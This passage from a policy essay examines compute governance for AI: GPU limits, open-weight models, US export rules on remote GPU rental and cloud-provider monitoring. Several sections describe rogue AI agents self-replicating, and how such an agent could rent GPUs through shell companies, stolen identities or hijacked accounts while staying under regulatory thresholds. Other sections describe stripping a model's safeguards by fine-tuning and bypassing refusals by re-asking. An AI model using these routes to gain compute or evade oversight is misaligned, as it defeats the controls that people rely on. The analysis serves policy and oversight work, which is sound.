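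The hardest chips to classify are in between. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 is a professional desktop card that uses the same processor design as the RTX 5090 but has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than an H100. The treaty's co-author expected such cards to count as AI chips and left the exact definition to a future technical body. The two cards would look almost the same under a definition based on speed, but a memory limit could separate them. That limit would also give manufacturers a reason to sell cards with memory just below it.

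### Agents on a home computer

Alexander's defence is about training. The comparison is much less favourable to the plan for running a finished model, where memory speed matters most, because the H100's memory is less than twice as fast as the RTX 5090's.

The small open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B takes up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. An RTX 5090 could read those weights about 130 times a second, so one agent could produce up to 130 tokens a second. If each agent needs 2 gigabytes of working memory, the same guess as before, the card has room for nine agents, each producing up to 57 tokens a second. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B, a slightly older model of the same size, copied itself to a new machine in a third of attempts.

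Much larger models can run on a computer with no separate GPU. In 2025 Apple sold a version of its Mac Studio desktop for about $9,500 with 512 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the 4-bit weights of GLM-5.3, whose predecessor directed the worm in Anthropic's experiment. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would also fit, and could in theory produce about 100 tokens a second because it reads only 8 gigabytes per token. Apple sold the machine to video editors and programmers, and a rule about chips as expensive as the H100 would not cover it.

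An agent on a home computer only needs to be better than its victims to commit fraud or break-ins. Some readers saw no reason to worry about home machines, because the models in data centres would always be far more capable. That gap may protect the world from a home-built superintelligence, but it doesn't prevent these crimes. Plan A's chip rules would do little about such agents. The plan relies instead on a ban on new open-weight models after 2030, which would stop home users from getting more capable ones.

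### The objections in "Is it Actually a Deal?"

A computer at home is also the surest way to use AI without being watched. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Plan A would make nearly all other AI use visible to governments. Inspectors could tap the optical cables and read the chips' inputs and outputs in plain text. If people use AI for business, engineering and political campaigns, as the plan predicts, a government could follow almost everything that matters.

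The plan includes a promise that some consumer AI services would keep no record of what users type, but according to the essay, this covers little computing power. Services with a firm guarantee could use at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, and those with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee could use at most 100 million. Up to 100 billion could run with no such protection. At those limits, only about 0.1% of the world's AI computing power would come with any promise of privacy, and only a millionth would come with the firm guarantee. The plan also wouldn't force a government to keep the promise, since both countries could drop it without endangering their deal.

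One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would probably be worse without a deal, because fewer companies and countries would then control the best AI. The author added that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with far more private computing. This concession is significant because, if it is right, the plan's supporters could drop the restrictions that home users dislike most. Dropping them would also leave more capable agents running where no inspector could see them.

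The essay's other objections concern the deal between the two governments. Plan A describes in detail how each could see and stop the other's computing, but not how they would settle a disagreement about what to allow. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after their release. American regulators consider this dangerous and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. The essay argues that countries sign agreements to avoid settling disputes by threats, and that neither government would let its rival shut down much of its economy without clear rules about when it could do so. The author replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and that the group would welcome a better one.

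China also might not want the deal. The plan assumes China would join because it was losing the race. The essay puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries. Its leaders may therefore not feel they are losing. The author conceded that this would weaken China's motive but thought it would strengthen America's, since whichever country is falling behind has more to gain from a deal.

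### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states have been moving in the opposite direction. In April 2025 Montana passed the first right-to-compute law in the United States, Senate Bill 212. It protects people's ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes", and defines those resources broadly enough to include GPUs and AI software. The law treats government restrictions on this ability as infringing on the rights to property and free expression, and requires them to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

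This resembles strict scrutiny, the toughest test that American courts apply to laws that restrict basic rights. The state must show that its goal is of the highest importance and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. The act's examples of qualifying goals include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances caused by data centres. It also requires operators to have a risk management policy when an AI system controls critical infrastructure such as a power station.

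The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model bills, has adopted a version of Montana's right-to-compute law for other states to copy. Ohio legislators introduced a right-to-compute bill in 2025, and New Hampshire legislators proposed a state constitutional amendment. The amendment would give stronger protection, because a legislature can repeal an ordinary law whenever it has the votes.

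A Montana court would probably strike down a state rule that limited gaming cards or required locks on them, since the state could watch for unusually large purchases instead. A duty to register clusters of more than 16 H100s would be more likely to survive because it would affect few people and let them keep their hardware, though the state would still have to convince a judge that the danger was real. Since the act protects use "for lawful purposes", the legislature could also try to make a particular use illegal, such as training a model above a certain size, and then argue that the act no longer protected it.

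None of this would block Plan A or MIRI's treaty if the United States adopted either one, because valid federal laws and treaties override state law, including state constitutions. But a state could make enforcement harder. The Supreme Court has held that Congress can't order state officials to carry out a federal programme, so Montana could refuse to let local police help federal agents search for small clusters. Without that help, agents could still easily find large data centres, but would have trouble finding a few servers in a basement.

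## Open-weight models and the objection from open access

Open-weight models are the hardest case for a limit on GPUs, and many people who want powerful chips at home want them to run these models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer vet users, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Restricting data or algorithms wouldn't help either, because the training is finished. Hardware is the only physical input left to control, but the strongest open-weight models fit on only one to three servers of eight H100s each.

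### How far open models are behind closed ones

On December 3, 2026, the best open model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index and looked up when a closed model had first reached it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 368.

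The gap is wider for hacking, the ability that matters most for an agent trying to spread. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them try to attack a simulated company network, an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the network. The table adds estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

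| Estimate | Ability tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months (6 for American models) |

The true gap is probably somewhat larger. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores. Tests by Amazon (2026) support this. On a public coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 78% and Anthropic's closed model Opus 5.5 scored 71%. On Amazon's own software tasks, which it keeps out of training data, Kimi scored 59% and Opus 85%. Kimi was closer to GPT-5.5, a closed model from April that scored 55%.

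Even so, a limit on GPUs would delay access to new abilities only briefly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU match the best models of any size within a year. If that still holds, a rule that took away everyone's servers but left their gaming cards would delay their access to a given ability by roughly nine months at most.

Most of the leading open models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. France has Mistral. In the United States, OpenAI and Google have published smaller models, and Amazon released Ergo on December 1. A shortage of GPUs may be one reason companies publish their models' weights, since other companies can then run the models on their own chips. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after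 it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity.

### American companies that use Chinese models

American companies already use these models on a large scale. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report after a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

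Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending figures are a poor measure of how common such models are. The report therefore can't establish what share of American business depends on them, and three companies are too few for an estimate.

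The chairs compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairs expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. Their main remedy is for American developers to publish competitive models that companies can download and adapt.

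A limit on GPU concentration would probably affect these companies very little. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, and could continue to do so if those servers are in a registered data centre. The limit would mainly affect people and organisations that want to run a large model on their own hardware.

### What open access offers, and what a GPU limit would do to it

Privacy is the simplest reason to run a model locally. As AISI notes, an organisation can host an open model privately, without sending data back to the developer. A hospital could use one to summarise patient records without sending them outside the building. It could still do this under MIRI's proposed treaty, since 16 H100s are enough for most open models. Under Plan A, the hospital would have to send the records to an inspected data centre or use a much weaker model on an ordinary computer. According to TrustList's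 *Ergo*, the smallest official version of Ergo's weights takes up 626 gigabytes, about twenty times what a top gaming card can hold.

Researchers need the weights for a different reason, which is to examine the calculations inside a model, change them and see what happens. Customers of a closed model usually see only its answers. AISI has a team whose safety research depends on this kind of access to the weights. Researchers could do the same work on rented GPUs, but only if the provider allowed it. For example, a researcher studying how easily a model's safeguards can be removed has to remove them, and an inspector could easily mistake that for preparation for a crime.

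Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's safety claims without its cooperation. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, though significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Anyone with a suitable server can repeat such a test on the same model. The developer of a closed model can change it between tests or refuse access. A strict GPU limit would give data centres a similar power to refuse testers. Government testers would still get access, but an independent critic of the government or of a large cloud company might not.

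The savings can be large. AISI estimates that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A GPU limit would reduce this benefit least, since licensed data centres could still compete to offer open models cheaply. But a university with an old server could no longer run a model for little more than the cost of electricity.

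Advocates of open access also don't want one company or government to decide who may use AI. Once somebody has downloaded a model, its developer can't alter or withdraw that copy. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warns that power may concentrate among model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners, and describes open-weight models as a way to prevent this. A strict GPU limit would remove most of that protection. People could keep their copies, but they would need a data centre owner's permission to run them, and five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

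From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a response to Sastry and colleagues by an opponent of AI regulation, accepts part of the case for hardware limits. It argues that governments can restrict chips with far less force than they would need to restrict research or trained models, and that a neutral cap on compute would in theory be the best compromise. Its objection is political. It argues that a state that insists on knowing everything about an area "will inevitably demand omnipotence over it", so a register of GPUs would lead to further control. "Inevitably" is too strong, since governments register many things without taking control of them, but a register does make later restrictions easier because officials already know who has the GPUs.

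### Safeguards that come off and copies that nobody can recall

The case against open weights is that releasing them is irreversible. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) value open models for the research they make possible, but warn that nobody can recall a released model and that users can train away its safeguards.

Developers usually safeguard a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests. This behavior is stored in the weights, so a little more training can reverse it. The House chairs put the cost at a few thousand dollars of compute. A limit on GPUs would do little to prevent this, because the extra training needs only a small cluster, and once one person publishes the altered weights, anyone else can use them.

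Some open-weight models have hardly any safeguards to remove. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again. According to AlgeriaTech, the French organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or biology tasks it was given. Z.ai was more careful with the next version, GLM-5.3, and staged its release behind safety evaluations. Developers have to run such tests before publishing a model, because afterwards they can no longer correct the problems they find.

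An attacker can do a great deal with a model that fits on one server, such as GLM-5.3. Software companies often publish the code of a security fix shortly before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The House chairs also cite public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

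The chairs conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking. They rely partly on an American developer's report that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model five months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 slightly further back on Epoch AI's broader index of hacking ability. The difference of a month or two matters less than how defenders use the gap. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards.

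Defenders can use open models too. Clem Delangue, the head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI model broke into its systems. In Delangue's view, systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI's Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both are probably right about different victims, since a software company with good engineers may gain more than it loses from open models, while a small hospital would face better attacks long before it could install better defences.

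### The order that switched off two closed models

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could stop people from using a closed model. On the afternoon of June 12, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreign nationals who lived in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign nationals from other users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

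The government had apparently learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the demonstration of this workaround had found only minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a workaround. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It also conceded that perfect safeguards are probably impossible at present. It tries to compensate by monitoring use and keeping customers' data for 30 days, which it could not do if people ran Fable on their own servers.

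The legal basis was new. Export controls normally cover goods, software and technology that leave the country or reach a foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The department had often sent American firms private letters restricting sales of chip equipment to particular customers, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

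On June 26 the department exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos. It withdrew the whole order on June 30, after 18 days, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. According to Alexander, the government allowed Fable's return only after Anthropic promised extra safeguards.

None of this would have worked on an open model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, as *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes, and no letter to Z.ai could have disabled the copies people then downloaded. On November 4, less than five months after the order, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on the general index Raschka used. Kimi may still be weaker at hacking, which was the government's concern. But if officials decided it was too dangerous, they could only forbid American companies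 from using or hosting it.

A strict GPU limit would let governments do something close to recalling an open model. If almost every chip that could run Kimi at a useful speed were in a monitored data centre, officials could order the data centres to stop running it. They would have to recognise altered copies, and small models would still run at home, but most large-scale use would end. This is a good reason to want the limit if open models become truly dangerous. Advocates of open access fear the same power, because the June order cut off hundreds of millions of people over what Anthropic considered a misunderstanding, but could not affect downloaded copies of open models.

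### Plan A's ban on new open weights

Plan A would avoid the need for recalls by stopping the supply of new open-weight models. After 2030, the United States and China would no longer let companies train them, but nobody would search private computers for old ones. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom but doubts there would be much left to ban. Recent open models cost over $100 million to train, and companies may be unwilling to give away a model that costs $10 billion. Interconnects also expects Chinese developers of open models to run short of money. Amazon's release of Ergo is some evidence that open releases could continue, because Amazon can afford large training runs and earns money by hosting the model for customers.

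In exchange for the ban, companies would have to publish the research behind their models. Any company with enough compute could then build a comparable model, and all companies would face the same limit on training. Countries that joined the deal would receive a share of the compute. The AI Futures Project predicts that under the plan, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. Planned Obsolescence, a blog sympathetic to the plan, argues that publishing research would also let people learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them.

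Published algorithms would replace only part of what open weights provide. They would help prevent one company or government from controlling all the best AI, since a user refused by one provider could try another in a different country. They wouldn't help a hospital that wants to keep its records in the building or a researcher who wants to examine a particular model. Neither could afford to train a model from the published algorithms, even if the law allowed it.

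Alexander doubts that governments would pass both the ban on open weights and the duty to publish research. A less idealistic government could adopt only the ban, which would concentrate power without the duty to publish to spread it. The United States would have an incentive to do this, because the ban would mostly stop Chinese products, while the duty to publish would make American companies give away their most valuable secrets. The ban is also easier to enforce, because everyone can see whether a company has put weights online, but a company could publish most of its research and withhold the most important part.

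Having many providers abroad might not help Americans much either. Alexander notes that foreign companies always comply in practice when the United States tells them to block American users. People could get around the block with a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. This would take some technical skill, but Alexander suspects that the people who have it are the same ones who could run an open model today.

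The ban would also come late. If open models are still three months behind in 2030, anyone will be able to keep a copy of a model nearly as capable as that year's best closed ones, and governments that want to stop people from running it will have to control the GPUs.

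## American rules on who may rent GPUs

The United States has no general limit on how many GPUs a person may own, but it has tried several times to control who may rent them. Rentals are easier to regulate than servers in private hands because a cloud provider knows something about each customer and can end the service within minutes. Officials designed the first proposal to deal with foreign hackers and the later rules to deal with Chinese AI companies, and did not have rogue agents in mind for any of them.

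### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud providers. On January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump had already signed an order asking for identity checks, because foreign hackers were renting American servers for short periods, launching attacks from them and disappearing before investigators could trace them.

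The proposal would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and the IP addresses the customer connected from. Providers would also have had to verify the customer's identity and make their foreign resellers do the same. The proposal set no minimum purchase, so these checks would have applied even to a foreigner who rented a single GPU for an afternoon.

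Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. This requirement came from Biden's Executive Order 14110, which set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the compute used to train GPT-4. Running a finished model would not have triggered a report.

The identity check would have been much more useful against a rogue agent than the training reports, but it covered only foreigners. Providers would first have had to determine which customers were foreign, and an agent with a stolen American identity would only have had to pass as American at that stage. It could also have broken into the account of a customer who had already passed the identity check.

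The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump then revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the training reports. Trump's 2021 order remained in force, but his administration's later rules on remote computing focused on China.

### Customer checks as a condition for selling chips to China

In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to sell some AI chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had refused such sales by default. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with a review of each application.

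The sales came with conditions, set out in the Federal Register. A company may ship to China and Macau no more than half the amount of a product that it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips over the internet. A laboratory in the United States, free of Chinese control, must also test a sample of the chips, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury.

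These conditions allow a lot of hardware through, since China can receive one H200 for every two that go to American customers. The customer check is also hard to enforce, because a Chinese company has to screen its own paying customers on behalf of a foreign government whose officials can't easily visit to check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called that month's signals mixed, because Congress was becoming more interested in restricting remote access just as the administration reopened direct sales.

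### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 19, 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could often rent one in another country, because the bureau had long held that export controls didn't cover computing capacity sold over the internet. A rule that took effect that day restricts such rentals.

Export law lets the bureau require a licence to ship a chip abroad, or to change its use or user within a foreign country. The rule adds § 744.24 to the export regulations, which makes this licence depend on who will use the chip remotely. The rule therefore regulates remote access indirectly, although some news summaries describe it as treating remote access as an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the bureau has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without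 abandoning it entirely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips abroad with "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by asking no questions. Exporters and data centres have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

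The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips, in which case its owner or operator needs the licence. The bureau will decide each application individually.

This part of the rule applies to data centres anywhere abroad. A separate part requires a licence for any shipment of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because the bureau thinks smugglers are especially likely to divert chips from these countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter files reports.

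The main exception to the restriction on remote access is for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. According to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*, systems that generate text, images, video or code don't qualify. The exception would therefore not cover a company that rents GPUs to run AI agents.

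The rule gives data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way have about a month to arrive. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the bureau may still change the details.

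The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in its last days and that was never enforced. The repeal also removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced closed models.

### The trigger compared with a single server

The bureau defines "significant" computing power as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across the chips. The TPP of one chip is:

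**TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number**

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,824. With 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but each number has half as many bits, so the TPP is almost the same. Dividing 12 million by 15,824 gives a trigger of about 758 H100s.

The table compares the trigger with other amounts of hardware. Its agent counts are again based on the assumption that each server of eight H100s runs 70 agents on a trillion-parameter model.

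| Hardware | TPP | Share of the trigger | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server (8 H100s) | 127,000 | 1% | 70 |
| MIRI's treaty limit (16 H100s) | 253,000 | 2% | 140 |
| 94 servers (752 H100s) | 11.9 million | 99% | 6,580 |
| Biden's reporting threshold (about 100,000 H100s) | 1.6 billion | 13,000% | 875,000 |

Reaching the trigger would take about 95 servers, so even a Chinese company could rent 94 in one foreign data centre without anyone needing a licence under § 744.24.

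The trigger is fairly strict for frontier training. Running at half capacity with 8-bit numbers, 758 H100s would need about 21 years to match the largest training runs of 2025. They could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about a month and a half, though, so the rule leaves room for training smaller models.

The official text mentions "training or running" advanced models, but TPP is a poor measure of how many agents a group of chips can run. A server of eight H200s has enough memory to run over 300 agents, compared with 70 on a server of eight H100s, although each agent would run a little more slowly. The rule counts the two servers the same because their chips have the same TPP.

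A customer might also try to stay below the trigger by renting from several places. The bureau anticipated this and adds up the computing power of linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single unit. Twenty unconnected data centres with 700 H100s each would probably not count as linked. A customer would struggle to train one large model across them, but could use all 14,000 chips to run separate agents.

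### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Before the November rule, export controls had failed to keep many restricted chips out of China. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks where AI chips go, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. According to Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, this excludes chips that Nvidia designed to stay within the American limits. At 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H100s. This conversion is rough because newer chips use power differently, but the result is far above the 100,000 or so chips that Epoch AI thought smugglers and others had diverted in 2024.

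By contrast, much of the renting abroad was legal. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which found that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that the American government had chosen most of what the newspaper described. The system let Nvidia sell more chips and kept Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while the hardware stayed outside China.

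Confusion about the rules created another opening. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company, even one outside China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which seemed to suspend the older requirement too. The department clarified only on May 31, 2026 that the requirement still applied, as Greenberg Traurig explains. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped in the intervening year, and that the guidance didn't require data centres to stop using them.

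The controls still made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China. Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300s had risen to $2.8 million by early November 2026. That price suggests smugglers couldn't meet the demand, but it also gives them a strong reason to keep trying. *Jensen Huang is back*, by Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans after the November rule. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

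The rule moved many chips to new owners and users without taking them off the market. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that sellers were offering thousands of B300s originally meant for data centres that serve Chinese companies. Asian data centres were trying to rent their spare capacity to American customers, and rental prices had dipped. Anyone without an obvious link to China, including a rogue agent posing as an American start-up, could therefore rent a little more cheaply than before.

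A vendor in Shenzhen's grey market said that Russians and Iranians also bought Nvidia chips there. Such a seller probably wouldn't ask whether a buyer was acting for an AI agent, although the agent would still need a human helper.

### Nvidia's limit on its cloud partners

Nvidia started to restrict rentals shortly before the government did. In early November it reportedly told cloud companies abroad that at least 51% of their business had to come from outside China. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes the 51% as a share of revenue.

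A chipmaker can impose a condition like this quickly, without a new law or a comment period, and cloud companies have to take it seriously because they depend on Nvidia for more GPUs. But the limit was loose. If revenue is proportional to the number of GPUs, a provider with 10,000 H100s could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the government's trigger. Because the limit was a percentage, a provider could also serve more Chinese customers by growing. Nvidia is also a doubtful substitute for a regulator, because it loses sales whenever it enforces the limit strictly.

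### The argument for treating chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a broader case for controlling access, arguing that governments should track advanced AI chips to keep them from rogue actors, mainly terrorists and other groups that deterrence may not stop. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

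Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the danger that AI could help a small group engineer a deadly virus or attack a power grid. Rival states would all suffer from this, so they share an interest in preventing it even while they compete. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise cooperated to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments did this largely by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium, which are much harder to obtain than the knowledge of how to build a bomb. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see AI chips as the equivalent. They want governments to license sales and transfers, track the chips and carry out inspections. They also want companies to protect their model weights from theft.

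The comparison works well for large amounts of hardware. A group that wanted to train a frontier model would need thousands of chips, and a good register would show where they had gone. The register would also discourage smuggling, because the last lawful owner would have to explain a missing chip. Unlike the November rule, it would not depend on the buyer's nationality.

Tracking chips the way inspectors track uranium works much less well for small amounts. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. A single stolen kilogram is too little for a bomb, but a single stolen server of eight H100s can run 70 agents. The chips sold by the end of 2025 would fill about 2.5 million such servers, so a register of chips would have to be almost complete to keep rogue actors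 from getting one.

The plan to protect weights from theft has also become less effective since 2025, because developers have published strong open models whose weights anyone can download. But those models may not yet be able to help with the attacks that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear most.

A register of locations also doesn't show who is using a chip. A rogue actor could rent GPUs from a cloud provider even if the government knew exactly where those GPUs were.

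### An agent as a customer

The November rule depends on where a customer is headquartered, and a rogue agent has no headquarters. If the agent rents through an American shell company, § 744.24 doesn't apply, however much computing power it rents. Even the fraud network imagined earlier could rent all of its 17,000 H100s without reaching the threshold, because the bureau counts only computing power for companies from the listed countries.

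Most agents would attract less attention than that. At $2 an hour for each H100, a server with eight costs $384 a day, or about $11,500 a month, which is an ordinary bill for a small software company. An agent could pay it with stolen money and a borrowed identity, or persuade somebody to open the account for it. It could also steal the password of an existing customer, who might not notice until the bill arrived.

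A general identity check would make it harder for an AI agent to rent GPUs. The models in the 2025 RepliBench tests struggled with such checks, although newer ones may do better. The 2024 proposal came closest to a general check because it applied to purchases of any size. To work against agents, the rule would also have to cover American customers and small foreign providers, and providers would have to repeat the check periodically in case an account had changed hands.

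Banks have checked their customers for decades, and criminals still open accounts through shell companies and people who lend their names for a fee. But the checks give investigators a name and a payment trail to follow. If a rogue agent rented GPUs, the trail might lead to an innocent person whose identity it had stolen, though the provider could still close that account and look for others opened the same way.

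Checking identities also can't show what a customer does with the GPUs. A real company with honest owners might start an agent and lose control of it, and the provider's records would still be correct.

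## Monitoring by cloud providers and the objections from privacy and market power

A cloud provider can do more than check a customer's name, because the customer's work runs on the provider's own machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest proposal for using this position to regulate AI. It focuses on frontier models, which few companies can afford to train, and would have providers ignore the great majority of customers, probably including a rogue agent.

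### Four jobs for a cloud provider

Governments already require banks and airlines to identify their customers, keep records and turn some people away. Heim and colleagues would give cloud providers similar duties:

- Security: protecting the models and data on their machines from theft
- Record keeping: storing basic facts about who used how much hardware, and when
- Verification: checking who customers are and whether their work matches what they have declared
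- Enforcement: slowing, suspending or refusing service to customers who break the rules

Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government before a very large training run. A customer rents enough GPUs for such a run but says it is training several smaller models. The provider compares that claim with how the customer is using the GPUs. If they don't match, the provider asks for an explanation, as a bank might ask about an odd transfer, and can suspend the job or inform the regulator. Most records would stay with the provider unless it found a violation or received a legal request.

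Providers already keep such records and close accounts, so Heim and colleagues rate both as highly feasible. They think providers' usual security is good enough against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not against government-backed hackers. They list shutting down a worm-like AI as something a provider might do, but concede that providers can't currently identify a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider could close a rogue agent's account once somebody had reported it, but might not find the agent without a report.

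Providers may also be reluctant to report their biggest customers. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, and other leading developers have close financial ties to the companies that rent them GPUs. Both sides profit from fast progress, which gives them a reason to hide violations together. Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections, a whistleblower scheme, licences for providers and possibly antitrust limits on these partnerships.

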